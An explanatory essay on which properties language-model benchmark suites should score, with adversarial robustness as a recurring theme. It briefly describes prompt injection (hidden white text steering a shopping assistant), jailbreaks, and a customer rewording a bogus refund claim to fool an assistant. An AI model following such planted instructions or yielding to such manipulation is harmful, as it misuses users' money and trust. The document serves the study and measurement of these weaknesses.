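# Choosing what a language model benchmark suite should score, including adversarial robustness

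## What a benchmark suite measures and who uses its scores

A benchmark suite is a set of tests that an organisation runs on many language models under common rules, publishing the results as a set of scores or one combined score. A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text, called the completion. The same model can draft a contract, mark homework or cancel a phone plan. No single test covers everything people do with it, so whoever builds a suite has to choose which tasks to include and which properties of the model's behaviour to score, such as whether its answers are right or whether it still behaves as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. The results table leaves out any property that isn't scored, even if it matters to the people who later rely on the model.

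### From one question to a score

A suite is made up of scenarios, each of which is one task together with its test items. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) lists the ten scenarios in HELM Lite, a small suite from Stanford University. They include medical exam questions, legal reasoning, questions about stories, translation, and two sets of mathematics problems.

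Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, follow one question through the whole evaluation process. It comes from the anatomy part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. The question is which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state, and the options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, with homeostasis marked as correct.

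The evaluator's software builds a prompt from the item, placing solved questions of the same kind (five in this case) before the new question and its options. It sets the randomness of the output to zero and limits the reply to one token (a word or a piece of one), so the model can return little more than the letter of an option. The software compares that letter with the answer key and scores a match as 1 and anything else as 0. The accuracy is the average score over all the anatomy items, which is 0.571 in the paper's illustration.

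A metric is a formula that turns a model's outputs into a number, and an evaluator can apply several metrics to one scenario. If the evaluator adds typos to the questions and scores each question by the model's worst result across its versions, the illustrative score falls to 0.551. Another metric compares the model's stated probabilities with how often it was right, and the average gap is 0.221, or about 22 percentage points. Exact match with an answer key makes little sense for longer outputs such as summaries, so a human or a second model grades them instead.

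The common rules matter because scores can depend heavily on the prompt. Liang and colleagues report that changing the details of the prompt can raise the same model's accuracy on the same scenario from 30% to 80%. Scores from two developers who each test their own model with their own prompts are therefore not comparable, even if both developers call them MMLU scores.

The publisher usually averages the scenario scores in turn, sometimes with weights, into a single headline number called a composite index. A widely quoted example is the Intelligence Index from the firm Artificial Analysis, whose fifth version combines nine evaluations.

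### The properties that can get a number

Research groups name these properties differently. Liang and colleagues call them "metrics", while *VHELM* (2024), a suite for models that read images as well as text, uses "aspects". "Dimension" is handier because it leaves "metric" free for the formula. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also uses "dimension", and is the source of the subscription example in the table.

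| Dimension | What it measures | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of tasks the model gets right | A support assistant answers 90 of 100 billing questions correctly |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of the same task end the same way | Two customers make identical refund claims; one gets the money and the other does not |
| Natural robustness | How well performance holds under ordinary variation such as typos, rewording or a tool that times out | The assistant understands "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" |
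| Calibration | The match between the model's confidence and how often it is right | Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% turn out correct |
| Abstention | Declining to answer instead of guessing | With no data on a shop's holiday hours, the assistant admits that it does not know |
| Over-refusal | Refusing harmless requests | The assistant will not explain how to kill a frozen program, because of the word "kill" |
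| Adversarial robustness | How well performance holds when someone searches for inputs that make the model fail | A customer rewords a bogus refund claim thirty times, looking for a version that works |

An adversarial robustness score depends on the attacker as well as the model. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, access and budget. For example, the attacker might be a customer with an ordinary chat account and one free hour who wants an undeserved refund. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce content that it should refuse, such as a request for a scam email presented as a scene in a novel. Prompt injection places instructions in material that the model reads on someone's behalf. For example, a web page might contain white text instructing a shopping assistant to buy the most expensive kettle.

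Evaluators can use a fixed attack set, written in advance and identical for every model, or adaptive attacks, which they adjust in response to the model under test. The usual metric for both is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the attacker reaches within a stated number of attempts. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives the share of attack goals that the model resisted.

Any of these numbers can also fail to measure what it is labeled as measuring. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing*, interviewed 19 people who work with benchmarks. One of them, a doctoral student building medical tests, said that results on multiple-choice medical questions did not carry over well to work in a clinic. A model's accuracy on the exam may be correct, but a hospital needs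 to know its accuracy in clinical work.

The early suites scored little besides accuracy. GLUE, from 2018, averaged scores on nine English-language tasks into a single number, SuperGLUE followed a year later with harder tasks, and MMLU in 2020 reported one accuracy figure across 57 subjects. Models then outgrew these suites. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that current models score above 90% on MMLU, which leaves little room to tell the best ones apart. Suites that score many dimensions began in 2022 with HELM, the parent of HELM Lite. Liang and colleagues designed it to score accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency on the same scenarios wherever they could. *VHELM* extended the approach to images. Rabanser and colleagues, who cite HELM as an inspiration,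 built twelve metrics for agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software tools.

### Who reads the scores, and what they do with them

Developers use suites long before they release a model. Training a large model is expensive, so a team choosing between two datasets will train a small model on each, run the suite on both, and train the large model on the dataset whose small model scored higher. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested how reliable this method is. They compared models trained on 25 different datasets, which form 300 pairs, and measured the share of pairs that small models ranked in the same order as models with a billion parameters. They call this share "decision accuracy".

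On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of billion-parameter models varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 saved versions from training, with no change of method. A team that chooses its data using such a noisy score is choosing partly at random. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between models by this variation within a training run. Benchmarks with a higher ratio had higher decision accuracy (a correlation of 0.79), while neither the spread nor the variation predicted much on its own.

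The same scores later appear in the model's announcement. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported that the model led the Artificial Analysis index with 59, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though it came first on only four of the nine evaluations. The article also suggested that the lowest score for hallucinations, or confident false statements, could be a selling point with governments and institutions. Soon afterwards, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (PYMNTS) reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, led with 65, and described the index as "the independent scorecard both companies cite".

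Companies also publish their own tables of benchmark scores. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) advises readers to treat such figures as claims, which seems right, although they don't always favor the company that publishes them. In Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2, the model scores 51.4% on a test called AutomationBench, below Gemini 4 Carbon's 53.9%.

Buyers and product teams are warier of benchmark scores than the announcements might suggest. Among the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed, a low score could rule a model out, but a high one was not enough to get it deployed. A software developer had never seen anyone decide a launch on a benchmark. A senior engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare two people's health. Researchers gave scores far more authority. One team leader said that an academic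 paper that fails to beat the benchmark will not get published, and a research engineer described a very bad result as a "hammer blow" that can end a project. The nineteen interviews, all with people in the United States, cannot show how common each attitude is, but they do show that a score that would settle a decision in a research group may only start the discussion in a product team.

Governments use benchmark scores both to buy AI systems and to oversee them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much of this work. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body and not a regulator. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which presents a January 2026 draft guide, includes procurement among the decisions that good evaluation can inform. NIST also lists an agreement for CAISI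 to support AI evaluation in federal purchasing. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) used a five-domain suite and placed the Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier.

A relative comparison is enough for that purpose, but not for judging whether a system is safe to release. A policy researcher told Hardy and colleagues that informing policy requires understanding what models can do in absolute terms, and that this is much harder to learn from a benchmark.

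### On average, every time, and under attack

Much confusion about benchmark scores comes from using a score that answers one question to answer a different one. Most headline scores are averages. A company that sorts ten thousand survey comments by topic needs an average, because a few hundred scattered mistakes will hardly change its totals.

A customer with one refund claim and a firm that lets a model handle such claims unsupervised both need to know how consistently the model succeeds. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the group around Rabanser, points out that two models with identical accuracy can fail in different ways. Suppose both solve 70 of 100 tasks. The first always fails on the same 30, so its operator can identify those tasks and pass them to a person. The second has a 70% chance of solving each task. Over four runs, the first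 model solves 70 tasks every time, while the second solves only about 24 tasks in all four runs if its runs are independent.

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k runs, which suits a programmer who can test each attempt and discard the failures. Pass^k is the share it solves in all k runs. According to the Princeton comment, 90% accuracy may be enough when a person checks the work but too low when nobody does.

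Performance under attack has to be measured separately from the average and every-time scores, because the attacker picks the input. If a model mishandles one phrasing in a thousand, ordinary users will seldom hit it, and both scores can be excellent. An attacker who finds that phrasing can use it repeatedly. Much careful work on evaluation deliberately leaves attacks out. Rabanser and colleagues restrict reliability to natural variation and accidental faults, and do not test attacks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, places adversarial probing outside the scope of its best-practice document. Both state this limit openly, but a reader who sees only the word "reliable" in a summary could easily miss it.

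Three models, invented for the purpose, make the difference concrete.

| Invented model | Average accuracy | Tasks solved in all of four runs | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| B | 88% | 80% | 75% |
| C | 84% | 72% | 95% |

With one attempt at each of a thousand customer requests, A would get 20 more right than B. With four attempts at each, B would get all four attempts right on 100 more requests than A. Of a hundred attacks, 40 would succeed against A and five against C. Each developer could write a truthful announcement that puts its own model first, so the announcements alone would not show which of the three is best.

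## Listing the candidate dimensions and choosing a selection rule

Nobody can score every property of a language model, and a builder who lists candidates from memory will tend to list the ones they already study. HELM, Stanford's 2022 suite, is an unusually well-documented attempt to avoid this bias. Liang and colleagues compiled a long list of properties from outside their own group, cut it with a stated rule, and published both the list and the rule, so anyone can check what was dropped at each step.

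### From conference topics to seven metrics

Liang and colleagues began with a public calendar of AI conference deadlines. For each conference, they read the call for papers or the list of subject areas and translated the topics into properties that a useful system should have. The language-processing conferences gave them eleven, including accuracy, toxicity and robustness. A conference on fairness and accountability added oversight and participatory design. The combined list has 32 properties, including creativity and emotional intelligence.

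A list made this way reflects the interests of the people who attend the conferences. In the published table, security appears under four of the nine conference groups, but not under language processing or general machine learning. The table includes no security conferences. Liang and colleagues accept that asking people outside universities might improve the list.

They then sorted the 32 properties by what an evaluator would need in order to measure them. In the table below, black-box access means that the evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs but cannot look inside the model.

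| What the evaluator needs | Number of properties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the developer created the model | 9 | Privacy, training efficiency, environmental impact |
| A model with a particular structure | 2 | Explainability, provenance |
| More than black-box access | 1 | Interpretability |
| Knowledge of the wider system around the model | 4 | Security, reliability, maintainability, transparency |
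| Knowledge of the social context | 9 | Accountability, legality, user experience |
| None of the above | 7 | Accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, inference efficiency |

HELM kept only the dimensions in the last row of the table. It compared 30 models from 12 organisations, some of which had disclosed very little about how they built their models. HELM could not have scored those models on a property that requires inside knowledge.

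Liang and colleagues made a small exception to the selection rule for training efficiency and environmental impact, because some developers publish the necessary figures. They grouped both with inference speed under "efficiency", which left HELM with seven metrics.

Security and reliability were excluded because both depend on the software and people around the model. For example, someone might trick a model into approving a bogus refund, but no money moves if the shop's software doesn't let the model make payments. Both properties also depend partly on the model itself, and an evaluator can test that part from outside. Rabanser and colleagues later did this for reliability by running agents repeatedly and varying their inputs.

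HELM then tried to measure all seven metrics on each of its 16 core scenarios, to show trade-offs within one task and to stop the other properties from becoming an afterthought to accuracy. Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 scenario-metric pairs. Eight of the 14 gaps are bias and toxicity scores for four multiple-choice scenarios, where the model writes no free text to examine. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness scores for two summarisation scenarios. If an evaluator alters the wording of a news article, it is hard to specify how the summary should change, so a robustness score there might not mean much.

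### Why HELM left out attacks

HELM's robustness metric covers only natural perturbations, such as typos and changes of capitalisation. For two scenarios, HELM also uses human-written variants in which a small edit changes the correct answer.

Liang and colleagues left adversarial robustness out of HELM because approximating a model's worst case takes many adaptive queries, which they judged infeasible at HELM's scale. They considered attacks by human testers very relevant but too difficult to scale.

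By a rough calculation, testing adversarial robustness could have taken nearly three times as many queries as the rest of HELM. HELM's evaluation took about 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and some 19,500 GPU hours. If an attacker had 100 tries at each of 1,000 questions in each of the 16 scenarios, testing 30 models would take 48 million queries.

Adversarial robustness and security therefore dropped out for different reasons. An attacker with an ordinary chat account has only black-box access, so adversarial robustness meets all three of HELM's stated conditions and was excluded because of its cost. An evaluator can lower that cost by attacking fewer models or using fewer questions. Security fails the stated rule, and an evaluator could not learn at any budget what permissions a future shop will give its assistant. Evaluators can replace adaptive queries with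 a less expensive fixed attack set, but NIST describes models' growing robustness to known static attacks as a key challenge for benchmarking.

The larger weakness of HELM's rule is that it selects properties because they can be measured, whether or not they are important. The rule kept inference efficiency on the list but removed privacy. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee name societal relevance and coverage as grounds for selection alongside feasibility, but the step that produced the metrics took every property that met the conditions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that what HELM measures largely reflects what was feasible. They listed user experience, linguistic plausibility and provenance as the missing metrics that most needed work, and did not mention security or adversarial robustness.

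HELM's selection rule is hard to manipulate because its conditions give a builder little opportunity to favour a particular model. A builder who selects by importance has to defend a view of what is important, and may be tempted to choose one that suits a particular model. HELM also publishes its list of 32 candidates, so readers can see what was left out, though few people who see a results table will go back to the list.

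HELM is also unlikely to fill the gap now. According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Volunteers look after the code, and the maintainers will not add new features or put new evaluations on the leaderboards. They still accept code contributions of widely used or peer-reviewed scenarios, so someone could add an attack test, but its results would not appear on the public leaderboards.

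### Starting from the claim

A builder can also start by writing down the claim the score is supposed to support, then score whatever could make that claim false. The builder then considers construct validity during planning, when the suite can still change.

The psychologists who developed the idea of test validity distinguished several kinds of evidence for it. Content validity, the most useful for choosing dimensions, is the extent to which a test covers all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. A suite that tests only typos has poor content validity as a measure of robustness, however carefully its builders generated the typos. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with those of tests of similar things, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate with those of tests of different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks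 to 56 AI benchmarks.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that their builders often skip this work. The review started from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection by hand. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what it claimed to measure, what task stood in for that property, how its builders scored the task, and what they concluded from the scores.

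Most articles (78.2%) defined the property they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". In 61.2% of cases, the property combined several abilities. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

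In the review, two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 articles. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Still, the weaknesses were so common that moderate disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to explain them. The review also covers only conference papers, which excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

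Bean and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist of eight recommendations, three of which can serve almost directly as a procedure for choosing dimensions: defining the property precisely, stating which aspects the test excludes, and measuring any components separately. They illustrate the checklist with GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. A model needs reading comprehension, logical reasoning and arithmetic to solve these problems, and a single accuracy figure does not show which of the three failed. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want greater clarity when people use its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

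The claim rule works well when the claim is specific. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for single professions, which weight each capability by how often it appears in that profession's real tasks. The index for finance and accounting gives 30% of its weight to multi-step office work and 25% to business knowledge. A reader can dispute those weights by comparing them with the actual job.

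A general suite offers no such comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the firm's main index as a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence". Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model is less intelligent if white text on a web page can redirect it, so that description can't be used to decide whether attacks belong in the index.

Builders can also exploit the rule by narrowing the claim. If they find attack testing too expensive, they can define reliability as performance under ordinary conditions, and the suite will be valid for that narrower claim.

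### Starting from the consequences of failure

Engineers who build aircraft or chemical plants usually begin by listing the possible failures. They estimate how often each will happen and how much harm it will do, and give most attention to those where the product of the two is largest. By the same rule, a benchmark suite should score the dimensions behind the failures with the largest expected harm, even if those dimensions are hard to measure.

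Princeton University's *Methodology* for its agent reliability scores includes a safety measure of this kind. A language model reads the record of each task and looks for broken constraints, such as exposing personal information or performing an irreversible harmful action. It rates each violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is then

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the worst violation in those tasks).

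An agent that commits a medium-severity violation in 10% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.95, the same as an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 5% of its tasks. The weights treat one serious violation as equal to four minor ones, which may be about right for a calendar assistant but is surely wrong for an agent that can delete a hospital's records. Designers of a general suite have to set these weights without knowing where anyone will use the model.

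Attacks are also hard to weight by frequency, because their frequency depends on the attacker. An assistant may go a year without an attempt and then face thousands in a week because someone has posted a trick that works. Past frequency is therefore a poor guide to the next month. Weighting by ordinary work activities, as the profession indexes do, leaves attacks out altogether, because being attacked isn't one of those activities.

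A builder can avoid estimating frequencies by choosing a few serious hazards and testing each one. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, did roughly this for the Risk Index on its AI Dashboard. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes six tests of high-risk behaviour. They cover resistance to jailbreaks, willingness to answer biology questions with dangerous uses, overconfidence on difficult academic questions, false answers given under pressure, strategic deception in text-based scenarios, and harmful actions in text games. The index therefore includes attacks, but the choice of hazards depends on its builders' judgment.

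### Starting from what separates the leading models

Publishers of rankings have a practical reason to prefer tests on which the top models score differently. A saturated test, such as MMLU, has become too easy for those models, so publishers cannot use it to rank them. Artificial Analysis gave reduced saturation as one reason for the changes in version 4.3 of its index, which replaced a set of command-line tasks with a harder set. The current version goes further by using only the 40 hardest of the 70 problems in the physics test CritPt, and the firm may adjust the scale for its office-work test to keep scores apart as models improve.

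Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, solves the same problem differently. Its Capabilities Index uses results from models tested on more than one benchmark to estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty, and places all the models on a single scale. An old, saturated benchmark can then stay in the index and help connect early models with recent ones.

Choosing test items that separate models is sensible, as the work of Heineman and colleagues on noisy benchmarks suggests, but choosing dimensions the same way can remove ones that matter. Suppose all the leading models keep customers' addresses private in 99.9% of conversations. The test no longer separates them, so the builder drops it, and nobody notices when a later model manages only 97%. The rule also removes a dimension on which every model does equally badly. If a determined attacker could break all of them within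 an hour, a one-hour attack test would give every model the same score. The builder would drop the test, and buyers would lose the suite's most useful result, that every model can be broken that quickly.

The rule also depends on which models currently lead. A company choosing between small, cheap models may learn more from a test that the leading models saturated two years ago.

### What current suites score

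The table compares five suites on the dimensions defined earlier and gives the date of the description used for each row. "No" means the suite does not score that dimension separately.

| Suite | Description and date | Accuracy | Consistency | Natural robustness | Calibration | Abstention | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Classic | Liang and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Simulated | No |
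| Intelligence Index 5.0.1 | Artificial Analysis, 24 November 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Through the hallucination rate, at 5% | No |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI, 21 September 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| HAL Reliability | Princeton University, 12 March 2026 | Beside the total | Yes | Yes | Yes | Simulated, outside the total | No |
| AI Dashboard | Center for AI Safety, late 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes, in the Risk Index | No | Yes, in the Risk Index |

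"Simulated" means the evaluators calculated how accurate the model would be if it skipped the questions where its confidence was lowest. None of the five includes a score for over-refusal. HELM Classic is the original HELM, and HELM Lite is a smaller version that dropped most of the original's dimensions.

Only the AI Dashboard scores resistance to attack, and it does so in a Risk Index separate from its capability rankings. When the Center for AI Safety launched the dashboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led both the text and vision rankings but came ninth on the Risk Index. The index average does not show how a model handled jailbreaks, because it combines that result with five others.

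Two of the 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's list could be mistaken for tests of adversarial robustness. Adversarial NLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, using items that people wrote to fool earlier models. Every model now gets the same items, so the score measures language understanding on hard questions. Cybench consists of hacking challenges and measures how well a model attacks computer systems, not how well it withstands an attack. Epoch takes each model's highest score across settings such as the amount of thinking time. That suits an index of what models can do at their best, but an attacker is interested in the setting where the model does worst.

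The Artificial Analysis index comes closest to scoring consequences in its office-automation test, which makes up 5% of the total. A model gets no credit for a task if it breaks one of the task's guardrails, for example by changing something it should have left alone. Nobody in the test is trying to cause mistakes, so the guardrails catch careless ones.

Attack tests more often have their own leaderboards or belong to safety suites. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* board scored models on 1,000 fixed, human-written prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and the company marked it as deprecated as of January 2025. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which grades AI companies, takes its safety-performance indicators from safety suites such as HELM Safety and TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness. This separation makes sense for specialists, but a buyer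 who consults a single general ranking will probably never see those results.

### Two rules applied to a customer-service assistant

Suppose an online shop wants to compare models for an assistant that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds of up to $60. The shop has the resources to score only three dimensions.

The shop starts with the claim rule and writes, "The assistant answers customers' questions correctly, however they phrase them, and treats identical cases alike." Correct answers call for the accuracy dimension, varied phrasing for natural robustness, and equal treatment for consistency. The shop would draw its test questions at random from real conversations, since Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling rather than using whatever data is easiest to obtain.

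For the consequences rule, the shop lists the failures it fears and estimates what each would cost. The figures here are invented.

| Failure | Cases a month | Cost per case | Monthly cost | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer wins a bogus refund by trying different wordings | 50 | $60 | $3,000 | Adversarial robustness |
| The assistant invents a policy and the shop honours it | 40 | $50 | $2,000 | Abstention |
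| The assistant gives a wrong delivery date | 300 | $3 | $900 | Accuracy |
| The assistant misunderstands an unusual phrasing and the customer phones | 200 | $4 | $800 | Natural robustness |
| Two customers with identical claims get different answers and one complains | 20 | $30 | $600 | Consistency |

This time the shop chooses adversarial robustness, abstention and accuracy. Accuracy is the only dimension it chooses under both rules, so a different model could easily score highest on each suite.

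The first row of the table is the least certain, because the shop can count wrong delivery dates in past conversations but has no comparable record for a trick that nobody has found yet. The average of 50 bogus refunds a month assumes that once a year a successful wording spreads online and 600 people use it. If that happened only once in five years, the average would fall to 10 cases and $600 a month. Adversarial robustness would then tie for last place, and natural robustness would take its slot.

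The claim rule depends just as heavily on what the shop includes in its claim, a choice it may not notice it is making. The shop's claim describes honest customers asking questions. If the shop had added "and pays only valid refunds", a refund won by trickery would make the claim false, so adversarial robustness would have been on the first list too.

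## Testing whether a dimension adds information beyond accuracy

An important property may not need its own score if a score already in the suite predicts it. When HELM's builders released the smaller HELM Lite suite in December 2023, they left out HELM's typo tests and similar tests of fairness because both scores were well correlated with accuracy (Liang, Mai and colleagues, *HELM Lite*).

They dropped calibration, by contrast, because HELM's method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, and many newer models' interfaces don't provide them. A similar practical limit had shaped HELM's original list of metrics. HELM Lite covers only capabilities, and its builders left safety to a separate benchmark they were developing with MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium.

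HELM's results gave more support for dropping the typo tests than for dropping calibration. Across HELM's 30 models, accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated in every scenario, meaning that models that scored high on one tended to score high on the others. The relationship between accuracy and calibration varied, even between two similar tests of common sense. On OpenBookQA, more accurate models were better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8 (the maximum is 1), but on HellaSwag, more accurate models had larger calibration errors, with a correlation above 0.85. Readers could not work out a model's calibration from its accuracy, so HELM Lite lost information when it dropped the calibration score.

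The HELM team suspected that their way of measuring robustness partly explained why it matched accuracy so closely. Liang and colleagues repeat this caution and limit their claim to the "simple" metrics in the original suite. HELM's worst-case scoring produces part of the match, because a model that doesn't know the answer loses the point for both accuracy and robustness. The two rankings still differed in places. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ranked considerably higher for robustness than its accuracy would suggest.

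### Comparing a dimension with general capability

HELM's comparison used accuracy and robustness on the same questions. A broader check is whether a candidate score merely follows a model's overall ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed such a check for safety benchmarks. Their title is a name for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. For language models, the procedure has four steps:

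1. Run the same models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and put the scores in a table with one row per model.
2. Rescale each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark doesn't count for more just because its scores are widely spread. (The standard deviation is the typical distance from the average.)
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component. Each model's value on it is its capability score.
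4. Rank the models by capability score and by the candidate dimension, and correlate the two rankings. This is Spearman's correlation.

If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ the weights from step 3, then

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

For the 26 chat models in the study, this one number captured 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they cited a correlation of 0.815 between maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing.

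They then applied the procedure to six commonly used tests of adversarial robustness, scoring each so that a higher number meant a more robust model.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | The hard language-understanding items of Adversarial NLI | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, swapped words, paraphrases and other changes chosen to fool older models | 0.655 |
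| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes, optimised against newer models | 0.458 |
| Human jailbreaks | 1,405 jailbreak templates that people wrote | −0.314 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that a second model writes and refines | −0.428 |
| GCG | Computed strings of tokens added to a harmful request | −0.284 |

The tests in the top half of the table mostly measure capability. Ren and colleagues also checked the ordinary GLUE questions from which AdvGLUE was made, and scores on those had a correlation of 0.617 with capability, so the adversarial changes did nothing to separate the test from general ability. On the jailbreak tests, more capable models resisted somewhat less often, but the correlations are too weak to mean much with only 26 models. All three jailbreak tests used fixed attack sets, so the result doesn't show how the models would fare against adaptive attacks.

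The result also depends on the metric used for the dimension. Ren and colleagues found that the correlation between calibration and accuracy was 0.955 under one calibration formula and 0.201 under another. A benchmark builder who tested only the first formula would conclude that calibration is redundant.

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. Random numbers would also have a low correlation. Before adding a dimension on this evidence, a builder should run the test twice and check that the models rank in roughly the same order both times.

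### Newer studies of rewording, size and attacks

Recent papers seem to disagree about whether robustness needs to be measured separately. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that models become robust to rewording as they master a task, so researchers can put less effort into measuring it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found that larger models were not reliably more stable when the prompt changed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that greater size did not reliably protect models from attack unless they had safety training. Differences in study design explain much of this disagreement.

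| Study | Models | Measure of robustness | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | 9 open models on 6 datasets | Share of questions that get the same answer in all 24 versions | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy explains 92.4% of the variation |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee | 10 open models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, on 5 benchmarks | Gap between best and worst accuracy over four prompt versions | Number of parameters | Correlations from −0.244 to 0.474, none statistically significant |
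| Howe and colleagues | Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion | Share of initially correct answers that an attack makes wrong | Number of parameters | Larger models resist better on some tasks but not on others |

The 92.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.96, but each data point is one model on one dataset, and the datasets range from film reviews to graduate-level science. Much of the correlation could therefore come from differences in difficulty between datasets. A suite builder needs to compare models on the same dataset, where the results are mixed. On ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 43% on performance, and their robustness was 56% and 57%. On the reading test BoolQ, however, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models differed by one point in accuracy and by 22 points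 in robustness. The larger model gave the same answer to all 24 versions of a question for 78% of the questions, and the smaller one did so for 56%.

Karmakar and Chatterjee's results don't contradict this, because they compared robustness with size, not accuracy. Among models this small, size also predicts accuracy poorly. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, averaged 84% on the ARC-Challenge science questions, while Mistral-7B, nearly twice as large, averaged 78%. Phi-4-mini's scores also varied much less across prompt versions on a test of sentiment in film reviews, where the gap between best and worst was 8.4 points, against 50 for Mistral-7B. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

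The same study shows how a grading fault can look like a lack of robustness. One prompt version asked models to reason before answering, but the grading software read only the first character of the reply. On ARC-Challenge, the average accuracy of five models fell from about 80% to 14%. When Karmakar and Chatterjee graded the same replies with software that looked for the final answer, they recovered 93.8% of the loss. They had left this prompt version out of their robustness measure. If they had included it, the fault would have added large differences that accuracy could not predict, and a builder might have mistaken them for new information about the models.

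Howe and colleagues avoided the built-in link between accuracy and robustness in HELM's metric by attacking only examples that the model had classified correctly. Their attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to add. On film reviews, it succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about a fiftieth of its size. Accuracy would have been a poor guide to this difference, since even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of unattacked emails correctly.

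### Why the correlation falls among leading models

Buyers usually choose from a few leading models with similar accuracy. A correlation calculated across both strong and weak models exaggerates how well accuracy predicts robustness within that smaller group. Statisticians call this effect range restriction, and it can be large.

Suppose that accuracy and robustness have a correlation of 0.95 across all models, and that each has a standard deviation of 15 points. On average, a model with one more point of accuracy has 0.95 more points of robustness. Accuracy doesn't predict robustness perfectly, and the errors in the prediction have a standard deviation of

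15 × √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 4.7 points.

Now take only the leading models, whose accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points. Differences in accuracy now account for a standard deviation of only 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 points in robustness, while the prediction errors are as large as before. The correlation becomes

2.85 ÷ √(2.85² + 4.7²) ≈ 0.52.

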